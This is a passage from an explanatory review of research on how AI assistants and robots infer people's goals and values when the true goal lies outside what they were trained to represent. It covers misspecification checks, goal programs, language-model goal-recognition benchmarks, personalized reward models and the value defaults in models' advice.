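The check's reliability also depends on the amount of data. Schmitt and colleagues tested a network for a COVID-19 model on data from three simulators, each of which left out one part of that model. With a single time series, the check detected the mismatch 63 to 99.8 percent of the time, depending on the missing part. With five, it detected the mismatch almost every time. Germany's real case numbers from spring 2020 passed the check, and the team concluded that the model was adequate for that period. But a pass on a single series is weak evidence, since the check missed more than a third of the single series from one simulator.

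In a simpler task, networks had to estimate two averages from 100 data points. Two summary numbers are enough for this, and a network with two detected when the averages came from an unfamiliar range. It did not detect when the data were more spread out than in training, because the averages contain no information about spread. A network with four summary numbers detected this change, but the change also reduced the accuracy of its estimates more. Ignoring the spread did little harm here, since the network only had to estimate the averages.

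For an assistant, the discarded information could be the person's goal. Suppose the encoder keeps only the number of red choices minus the number of blue ones. A person with 12 red and 8 blue choices gets a summary of 4, which is rare in training, so the check would flag them. A person with 18 red and 2 blue choices gets 16, the average for simulated people who want red. If this person is actually choosing by distance, no check on the summaries can reveal it, because the encoder has discarded the distances.

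Schmitt and colleagues' comparison with a slower method shows when a network's answer differs from the posterior that Bayes' rule implies for its simulator. It can't detect a missing goal, because exact inference with only "wants red" and "wants blue" also gets the 20 choices wrong, and a network that matched exact inference would pass the comparison.

Most of the repairs that Kühmichel and colleagues describe for flagged data bring the network's posterior closer to the correct one for its list of goals, but they don't correct the list. One reweights samples from the network's posterior, which requires a likelihood that the engineer can compute. Another adds a training loss that rewards consistency with Bayes' rule, under which $p(b \mid g)\,p(g)/p(g \mid b)$ must be the same for every goal $g$. A third trains the network on simulations that include outliers, which makes it more robust but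 somewhat less accurate. For goal inference, this could mean adding simulated people who act at random, so that the network learns something like a catch-all.

### Training an agent to be careful with the unfamiliar

A designer could also train an agent to recognize unfamiliar situations and learn from experience how to treat them. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that an ordinary meta-trained agent acts in a new situation as if it knew the odds. People, however, tend to avoid bets whose odds are unknown, even when they would accept a similar bet with known odds. Economists call unknown odds *ambiguity*, as distinct from *risk*, where the odds are known.

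The team first trained 20 agents on the same tasks from different random starting parameters. These agents agree about familiar situations but tend to disagree about new ones, because training did not determine their answers there. The team then trained another agent, the top policy, which saw only the average and spread of their value estimates. Its training included some items that the 20 agents had never seen, so it could learn what usually happens when they disagree.

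In the main experiments, the agent chose between two urns of ten marbles each and received a reward that depended on the color it drew. The 20 agents trained with white, green and red marbles, and the top policy also trained with blue ones. The test added yellow marbles, which none of them had encountered in training. The more yellow marbles an urn contained, the more the 20 agents' estimates of its value differed. The top policy avoided urns with many yellow marbles if blue marbles had carried a penalty in training, and preferred those urns if blue marbles had carried a reward.

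The results were similar in a grid world, where an agent collected marbles. The cautious version left more of the unfamiliar gray marbles behind, but it also collected slightly fewer of the good green ones because it had to steer around the gray.

The top policy's caution thus depends on how earlier surprises turned out. An assistant might learn to continue when it should stop if the unfamiliar people it trained on had goals that were easy to serve anyway. Its designer would also have to supply those people by keeping some goals out of the first 20 networks' training.

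A more basic problem is that the method can miss a person who wants the nearest object. Disagreement among the 20 networks indicates an unfamiliar situation, but each walk to a red or blue object resembles the training examples. Because the networks were all trained on the same two goals, they could all output "wants red" when the person walks to a red object. Their outputs would be more likely to differ for someone who paced out both distances before choosing.

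### Why a flexible family makes detection harder

The more goals a robot can represent, the less likely it is to be missing a person's goal, but the harder it is to notice when one is missing. Bobu and colleagues consider this the main limit of their approach. One of the robot's many goals will often fit the person's behavior fairly well by accident, and the robot will treat the remaining mismatch as slight noise.

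A calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an assistant represents preferences as a weighted sum of 20 features, such as color, size and weight, but not distance. In each room, the person picks the object with the higher total. If the features vary independently from room to room, some choice of weights can perfectly explain *any* pattern of 20 choices. With 40 rooms, exactly half of all possible patterns can be explained perfectly, and with 60 rooms, about half a percent can.

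Twenty choices were enough to detect a poor fit when the assistant considered only "wants red" and "wants blue". With 20 features, some combination of weights could fit the same 20 choices by accident, so the assistant would need several times as many. Preferring simple explanations would help, since most of these accidental fits need an odd combination of weights, but it would also make it harder to recognize real preferences that are complicated.

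More rooms help only if the color of the nearest object varies between them. If it is red in every room, even a thousand rooms provide no evidence against "wants red". The assistant also has to judge many choices together. A walk to the red object fits one goal on the list and a walk to the blue object fits the other, so only the sequence looks odd. Variety also mattered in Bobu and colleagues' third condition, where the evidence against the laptop explanation came from people who passed close to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues call for research on how a robot could seek out such varied input.

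### What to do when nothing fits

An assistant that detects a poor fit still doesn't know what the person wants. It can ask, ignore the input, go back to an earlier plan, or add a new feature or goal.

Asking the person is the most direct way to get new information, but it takes their time. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, study how to ask as little as possible. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to a museum and expects to cross the river and walk through the city center, but doesn't mention this because every route they know goes that way. The agent knows about the metro and plans a route that misses both the river and the city center.

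Their method first lists every place the person might believe to be unavoidable, given several guesses about what the person knows. It then works out which of these places a single plan could include. If one plan can include them all, the agent doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise, the agent asks about one place at a time, starting with those it can't reach at all, until it finds a plan sure to satisfy the person or learns that none exists.

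On 4-by-4 grids, this took 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every place, or 22 to 41 percent fewer. On 8-by-8 grids, it took about 3 questions instead of 12 in three of the four environments and did not reduce the number in the fourth. Preparing the questions for the larger grids took more than five minutes. All the tests used simulated people who always answered correctly, and Tulli and colleagues list user studies as one of their next steps.

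The agent can ask only about places it already represents. Suppose the red-and-blue assistant asks, "Do you want red things?" and the person truthfully says no. Without a catch-all, Bayes' rule moves all the probability to "wants blue", so the assistant goes from one false conclusion to another. With the catch-all from the earlier calculation, more than 99.99 percent goes to "something else". The assistant still doesn't know what the person wants, but it has a reason to ask a more open question.

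*Ignoring the input* takes none of the person's time and prevents false learning. Bobu and colleagues suggest it for a robot that has a job to finish and receives only occasional corrections. In the coffee example, though, the arm returns to its original path and passes just as close to the person as before, so the person must keep pushing it away. Ignoring also works best when a single input looks wrong by itself, like a sideways push. The assistant in the color example would not know which of the 20 choices to discard. Kühmichel and colleagues describe training with outliers, which similarly makes networks less sensitive to unusual data.

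*Going back to an earlier plan* also undoes doubtful lessons that the assistant learned before it noticed the problem. In Bobu and colleagues' framework, this can happen automatically. At $\beta = 0$, every goal gives the behavior the same probability, so the posterior equals the prior, and the robot plans as if the person had done nothing. The tempering that Sun, Nicholls and Lee proposed in 2026 allows intermediate settings, since raising the likelihood to a small power keeps the posterior close to the prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues' top policy could learn a fixed default, such as stopping, if it also received the situation as input. They warn that it might then ignore the disagreement signal and fail when something truly new appears.

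How safe it is to return to the original plan depends on the plan. An assistant that fetches nothing until it understands the person only misses a chance to help, but a robot whose original plan carries hot coffee past someone's face has no safe plan to return to.

*Adding a feature or a goal* is the only one of the four that lets the assistant represent what it was missing. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could switch to a richer set of goals when it has low confidence in every goal it has. They also point out that a single correction is very little data for learning a new feature, and that a robot that keeps revising its goals risks fitting only the latest observations. The 12 red and 8 blue choices would fit "wants the nearest" perfectly, but in those rooms they might also fit "wants whatever is on the left".

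Recent goal-recognition systems such as GRAML and AURA leave this step to someone who already knows what is missing and can supply an example or a reward function. If a family member tells the assistant about the goal "wants the nearest", the assistant can identify it from the 20 choices already made, provided it recorded the distances. If it recorded only the colors, it has to observe new choices.

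## Language models and users with unfamiliar values

GRAML and AURA can't recognize a missing goal until someone supplies it. A language model might infer the goal without that help, because it was trained on human text describing people who want almost anything. Given the person's 12 red and 8 blue choices and the distances in each room, it could answer "wants whatever is nearest", although no engineer had listed that goal.

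A language model gives every string of words some probability above zero, so its support includes any goal that someone could state. An exact Bayesian reasoner could recover even a goal with a tiny prior after a few more observations. But a language model can't compare all possible sentences, so it has to propose the right goal and then favor it when the person's behavior supports it. The human text it learns from also covers some goals far more than others. For example, people write a great deal about wanting a promotion and very little about which chair they like to sit in.

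### Goals written as programs

One way to use a language model's breadth is to let it suggest goals and have another program judge them. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, represent a goal as a short Python program. The program takes a description of the objects in a scene and returns what the robot should achieve there, in what order and under what constraints. The system works as follows:

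1. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, looks at one to three demonstrations and proposes several programs that might explain them.
2. A planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstrations would be if the program stated the person's real goal.
3. The vision-language model receives the scores, with notes on what failed, and proposes better programs.
4. After the last round, the robot runs the best program in a new scene.

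The score approximates the likelihood in Bayes' rule. It accounts for what else the person could have done, so a detour suggests an intermediate goal only if a more direct route was available. It also favors specific goals when the behavior would otherwise be surprising. If only 5 percent of the easy ways to put a mug on a coaster keep the mug upright, a demonstration that keeps it upright favors "put it there upright" over "put it there" by a factor of about 20.

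A program can calculate new properties from the scene, so "fetch the nearest object" would take only a line or two. The system also rejects a program if any demonstration fails to achieve its goal. One trip to a blue object would therefore eliminate "wants red", whereas the assistant in the earlier example kept that goal by treating such trips as slips. However, a genuine slip would eliminate the correct program.

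Zandonati and colleagues tested the system on 35 tasks in a simple two-dimensional world. An easy task was to move all the red objects to one corner. A harder one was to move the circles to the top right if there was a triangle, and otherwise to move the boxes there. The comparison system used the same kind of program but let the vision-language model revise its own proposals without the planner's scores. The table shows how often the resulting behavior achieved the true goal in new scenes:

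| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Without planner scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30 percent | 19 percent |
| Spatial | 3 | 59 percent | 22 percent |
| With conditions, filtering or counting | 3 | 24 percent | 14 percent |

Two more demonstrations nearly doubled the success rate when the planner's scores were used, but hardly changed it otherwise. The vision-language model could express the goals, but it made little use of the extra demonstrations without those scores.

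On a real robot arm, the system found the right program in three of four long tasks from a single demonstration. Its success rate in new scenes was 42 percent after one demonstration and 57 percent after three. Without the planner's scores, the success rate after three demonstrations was 10 percent.

The programs can still express only some goals. Their basic relations describe whether an object is in something, on something or in the robot's grip, and they can also constrain how objects are positioned and held. The robot can only pick things up, move them and put them down. The programs can't express a wish for the robot to work quietly, because the scene description doesn't include sound. If the vision-language model never proposes the right program, the system selects the best-scoring wrong one, which is the same misassignment as before. The test tasks also used ordinary ideas such as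 color, shape, size and order, so they show that the system can recognize new combinations of ideas that the vision-language model almost certainly knew.

### How far the evidence changes the answer

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models use evidence well when the correct goal is on a list they are given. Each model received the rules of a small planning world, the starting situation, a list of candidate goals and some of an agent's actions. It had to give each goal a probability and name the most likely one, or several if they tied. The lists averaged between 2 and 20 goals, depending on the world. The models had no examples or special training for the task.

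The table gives the percentage of all problems across four worlds in which the true goal was among those named. The planning-based method works out which actions each goal requires and counts how many the agent has already taken.

| Recognizer | 10 percent of actions seen | 50 percent seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning-based method | 45 | 69 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 77 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 45 | 79 |
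| GPT-4o | 44 | 36 | 45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | 7 | 25 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, had the highest score when given 10 percent of the actions, partly because it returned 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the planning-based method. When given every action, it returned 1.3 goals on average and was nearly always right. Qwen often returned no usable answer.

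Gusmão and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that GPT-4o relied on what it already knew about such worlds, however much evidence it received. GPT-4o named 4.1 goals on average at first and 1.8 at the end with the same accuracy, which it could not have done unless the extra actions had helped. But they helped far less than they should have. In the world with the longest plans, GPT-4o saw about 52 actions and still included the right goal only a quarter of the time.

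OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The ranking doesn't simply follow model size or age. GPT-OSS-20B wrote roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900. GPT-OSS-20B may have done better because it worked through the actions before answering. The required format put the probabilities before the explanation, so a model that did no reasoning beforehand had to give them immediately.

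Recognizing a user's goal is much harder without a list of candidates. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, assuming the payment will go on a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays at once from a checking account and triggers overdraft fees. The request was correct but incomplete, because the person had a false belief about what the chatbot would do.

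The test used 500 generated problems in five planning worlds to reproduce this situation. The user had two to six goals, and the assistant knew only some of them. It also saw the user's intended plan, which relied on mistaken beliefs about the starting state. The language model had to name the user's goals, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every goal and no others.

Qwen3.5-27B did best on its own, but even in its best world it found the complete set of goals only 52 percent of the time. In a second experiment, the models first wrote questions for the user, and another language model that knew the goals played the user and answered. The table shows how often two models identified all the *hidden* goals, meaning those the assistant hadn't received:

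| World | Gemma-4-26B, no questions | Gemma-4-26B, after questions | Qwen3.5-27B, no questions | Qwen3.5-27B, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 18 | 55 | 27 | 35 |
| Making sandwiches | 24 | 32 | 25 | 22 |
| Delivering packages | 32 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| Planetary rovers | 29 | 39 | 56 | 52 |
| Satellites | 8 | 9 | 15 | 16 |

Asking questions helped Gemma in every world but had mixed results for Qwen. Both models also invented more goals after receiving the user's answers. The share of responses with at least one false goal rose from 17 to 33 percent for Gemma and from 11 to 36 percent for Qwen. The simulated user sometimes made false statements. At other times it listed the goals outright, so some of Gemma's improvement came from being told them. None of the models asked a question unless prompted to.

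Sikes and Sreedharan used models small enough to run on a single powerful processor or through an inexpensive service, so stronger models might do considerably better. The scoring is also strict, because a plan makes many facts true and doesn't always show which ones the user wanted and which are side effects. The model had no list of possible goals, but it did have a list of every fact a goal could be built from, such as "block 5 is on block 1". The test therefore could not include a user whose goal fell outside those facts, such as finishing before noon.

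### Each user as a task

Most language models learn what people prefer in a different way, from comparisons between two responses. A *reward model* gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the usual assumption is that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]}}.$$

A standard reward model scores a response the same way for every user, while a *personalized* one adjusts its scores to each user based on a few of that user's earlier choices. Each user is then a separate task, much as in meta-RL.

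Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, call their version Meta Reward Modeling. A user's reward is a weighted sum of base functions that all users share:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{u,K}\,\phi_K(x,y).$$

As in MAML, training searches for shared starting weights $w_0$ that work well after a gradient step, here on a few of a user's comparisons. It also improves the base functions and gives extra influence to users whose preferences the model still predicts badly. For a new user, only the weights change.

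The main experiments used only two base functions. When the model compares two responses, it computes $w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the differences in their base scores. Doubling both weights makes the model more confident but doesn't change which response it picks. The direction of the pair $(w_1, w_2)$, a single number, therefore determines all of a user's predicted choices.

Suppose one function scores thoroughness and the other friendliness, and a new user wants answers that admit uncertainty. If two answers tie on both functions, the model predicts that the user is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the weights. If the answers that admit uncertainty also sound friendlier, the weight on friendliness goes up, and the model will favor friendly answers even when they don't admit uncertainty. An earlier framework, *PAL* (2024), is similarly restricted because it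 describes every user, including a new one, as a mixture of the same few prototypes.

Cai and colleagues evaluated their method on 1,287 people who had compared chatbot replies and on 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They divided each group at random into "seen" users, whose data went into training, and "unseen" users, who supplied some comparisons only afterwards. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, using the same pretrained text representation that most of the competing methods used:

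| Data | Same reward for all, seen users | Same reward for all, unseen users | Personalized, seen users | Personalized, unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 64.3 | 64.2 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Reddit summaries | 67.8 | 67.8 | 68.7 | 69.0 |

A newer text representation raised the personalized scores for unseen users to 65.2 and 69.6. Personalization therefore adds about one percentage point, and it works as well for unseen users as for seen ones. But the unseen users were a random half of the group, so they want much the same things as the other half. Their preferences are new mixtures of known ones, which correspond to new goals inside the trained range. A few may have had preferences that nobody in the other half shared, but the average scores would not show this.

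On the chatbot data, accuracy for the worst tenth of users was only 38 percent, well below chance. Some of these users may have values the model doesn't recognize, but a group chosen for its low scores will score low partly by luck. If the model were right 65 percent of the time for every user, and each user had ten test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 37 percent. Retesting the same users on new comparisons would show whether the model misunderstands them.

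Adding more base functions brought no clear improvement either. People in these datasets may differ in only a few ways, or they may have made too few comparisons to reveal other differences.

### Reading a history without learning from it

A simpler way to personalize a reward model is to put the user's past choices in the prompt and rely on in-context learning. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether models trained this way use those choices. They swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" throughout a user's history, which turns it into the history of someone with the opposite taste. Of the predictions that had been correct, 86 percent stayed the same after the swap.

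The models did use the histories, which raised accuracy on one dataset's training examples from 48 to 97 percent. On new examples from the same dataset, the model with histories reached only 53 percent, compared with 50 percent without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned shortcuts, such as recognizing a user by the questions in the history.

Their remedy writes each past choice into a small part of the network. If $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, it updates a weight matrix $W$ by

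$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^{\top},$$

where $v$ is a direction associated with high reward and $\eta$ is the step size. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of every update. With this method, 78 percent of the correct predictions changed when the labels did, and accuracy on the same dataset rose to 75 percent. Meta Reward Modeling scored 70 percent there.

This fits the meta-RL results, where updating directly on new data worked better than interpreting it with a fixed procedure. The language models in this test had only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, so the 86 percent figure may not apply to the much larger models behind current assistants. But larger models are not reliably good at this either. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best general-purpose model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76 percent in every domain, and model size was a poor predictor of score.

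### Preferences that nobody in training had

A stricter test than randomly splitting users would remove everyone who cares about humor, for example, from the training data and then check what the model infers about a user who does. In the closest study, *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (October 2026), Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues ask whether a system can serve users whose rewards lie outside its training distribution.

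Their system learns from a crowd's comparisons between simulated behaviors, such as ways of driving that differ in speed, lane choice and collisions. An encoder first learns to summarize behaviors without using anyone's preferences. For each comparison, the system subtracts the summary of the rejected behavior from that of the preferred one. It then finds the main directions in which these differences vary, and describes a new user by how well each direction, or its opposite, explains a few of that user's choices.

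Kalra and colleagues report that this works for users outside the training distribution as well as inside it. The design gives some reason to expect that. An encoder trained to infer known goals can discard whatever doesn't help with them, but this encoder's training doesn't reward that. The directions also reflect how behaviors vary, and speed varies between two drives even if nobody in the crowd cares about it. In principle, the system could therefore represent a taste for speed that no earlier user had. But a user can also be outside the distribution because they balance familiar preferences in an unusual way, and success with such users wouldn't show that the system can recognize a preference for something no earlier user cared about.

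A language model can also write its own criteria. The reward model in *P-GenRM* (2026) scores responses on dimensions it writes for each user, such as "philosophical engagement" and "nuance". The dataset's own list has broader headings, such as style, fluency and factuality. Writing criteria for each user removes the fixed set of base functions but brings back the problem of accidental fits.

### The values in a model's advice

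When a model has little evidence about a user, its answer depends mostly on its defaults. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) measured some of these defaults by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts represented users from ten countries, sometimes by using the local language and sometimes by including a sentence such as "I am from India."

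Two other language models rated each of the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the country's attitudes, based on the World Values Survey. The average gap was +0.76, so the advice was, on average, more individualist than the survey-based scores. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India, but −0.43 for Japan.

This audit measures the values that models express in advice, so it is only indirect evidence about whether they can recognize a user's values. A model could correctly infer that a user puts family first and still recommend independence, or it could give suitable advice without inferring the user's values. The survey results are also national averages, and a Nigerian who asks a chatbot about leaving home may not hold the average view.

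Giving everyone the same advice could explain the gaps at both ends of the range, including the Japanese result, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of Japan in the training data. The country scores run from 1.94 for Nigeria to 4.07 for Japan, so advice with a constant rating of 3.7 would produce gaps of +1.76 and −0.37, close to the reported ones. Uniform advice doesn't explain India's gap, which is less than half of Nigeria's even though India's score of 2.08 is almost as low. The models evidently adapted to some users more than others.

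When the prompt named the country, using the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and had no significant effect on GPT-5.4's. All three models were slightly more deferential about challenging a manager than expected from the survey, so they were not uniformly individualist.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar default in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash. When made to choose between two options in each of 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit, all three models consistently favored exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection. This study also concerns the values that models express. It doesn't test whether they recognize a user's values, because a person who posts a dilemma has usually not decided which value matters more.

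### Inferring values from other values

Every method so far starts from something the user did, chose or said about the matter in question. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that such evidence can never cover everything people care about. He gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Most people have never had a chance to show this preference, but anyone could predict it because a scorpion threatens other things people value, such as their health.

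His proposal is to infer values from other values as well as from behavior. Let $r(o)$ be how much a person values an outcome $o$ for its own sake. The total value of $o$ also includes its expected effect on other outcomes $x_i$:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

The impact of $o$ on $x$ is the expected value of what happens with $x$ if $o$ occurs, minus the expected value if it doesn't. Suppose someone rates having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine cuts the risk from 20 to 5 percent. The vaccine's value is then $-0.5 - (-2) = 1.5$, even if it has no other benefit for the person. Seeing someone get vaccinated also suggests that they want to avoid the flu.

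An ordinary reward function can't represent this connection, because it records how much a person values each outcome but not why. De Font-Reaulx points out that a method that only assigns a high reward to being vaccinated can't then infer that the person wants to stay healthy.

Knowing the reasons behind a person's goal could be very useful when the goal is unfamiliar. If an assistant knows that someone has a sore knee and wants to rest it, it could infer that this person will prefer the nearest object before seeing them choose, even if nobody in its training wanted the nearest object. A language model is a natural source of knowledge about how reasons lead to goals, since human text contains many explanations of why people want things.

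The proposal comes with no experiments, but *PACIFIC* (2026) tests a similar idea. A language model predicted a user's answer to a question from the user's preferences on other subjects. When those preferences reflected the same personality trait as the question, accuracy rose from 46 to 82.5 percent. Preferences that reflected a mix of traits were only slightly better than none. However, someone had to select the relevant preferences in advance, which an assistant in use would have to do itself.

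The inference also depends on knowing what the person believes. De Font-Reaulx considers someone who smokes only because they wrongly think it is harmless. An assistant would correctly infer from their beliefs that they value smoking, but he leaves open whether it should then help them smoke. A person's other values also can't reveal what they value purely for its own sake. An assistant could predict that someone with a sore knee will take the nearest object, but to learn that someone with healthy knees just likes taking whatever is closest, it would have to watch them choose or ask them.
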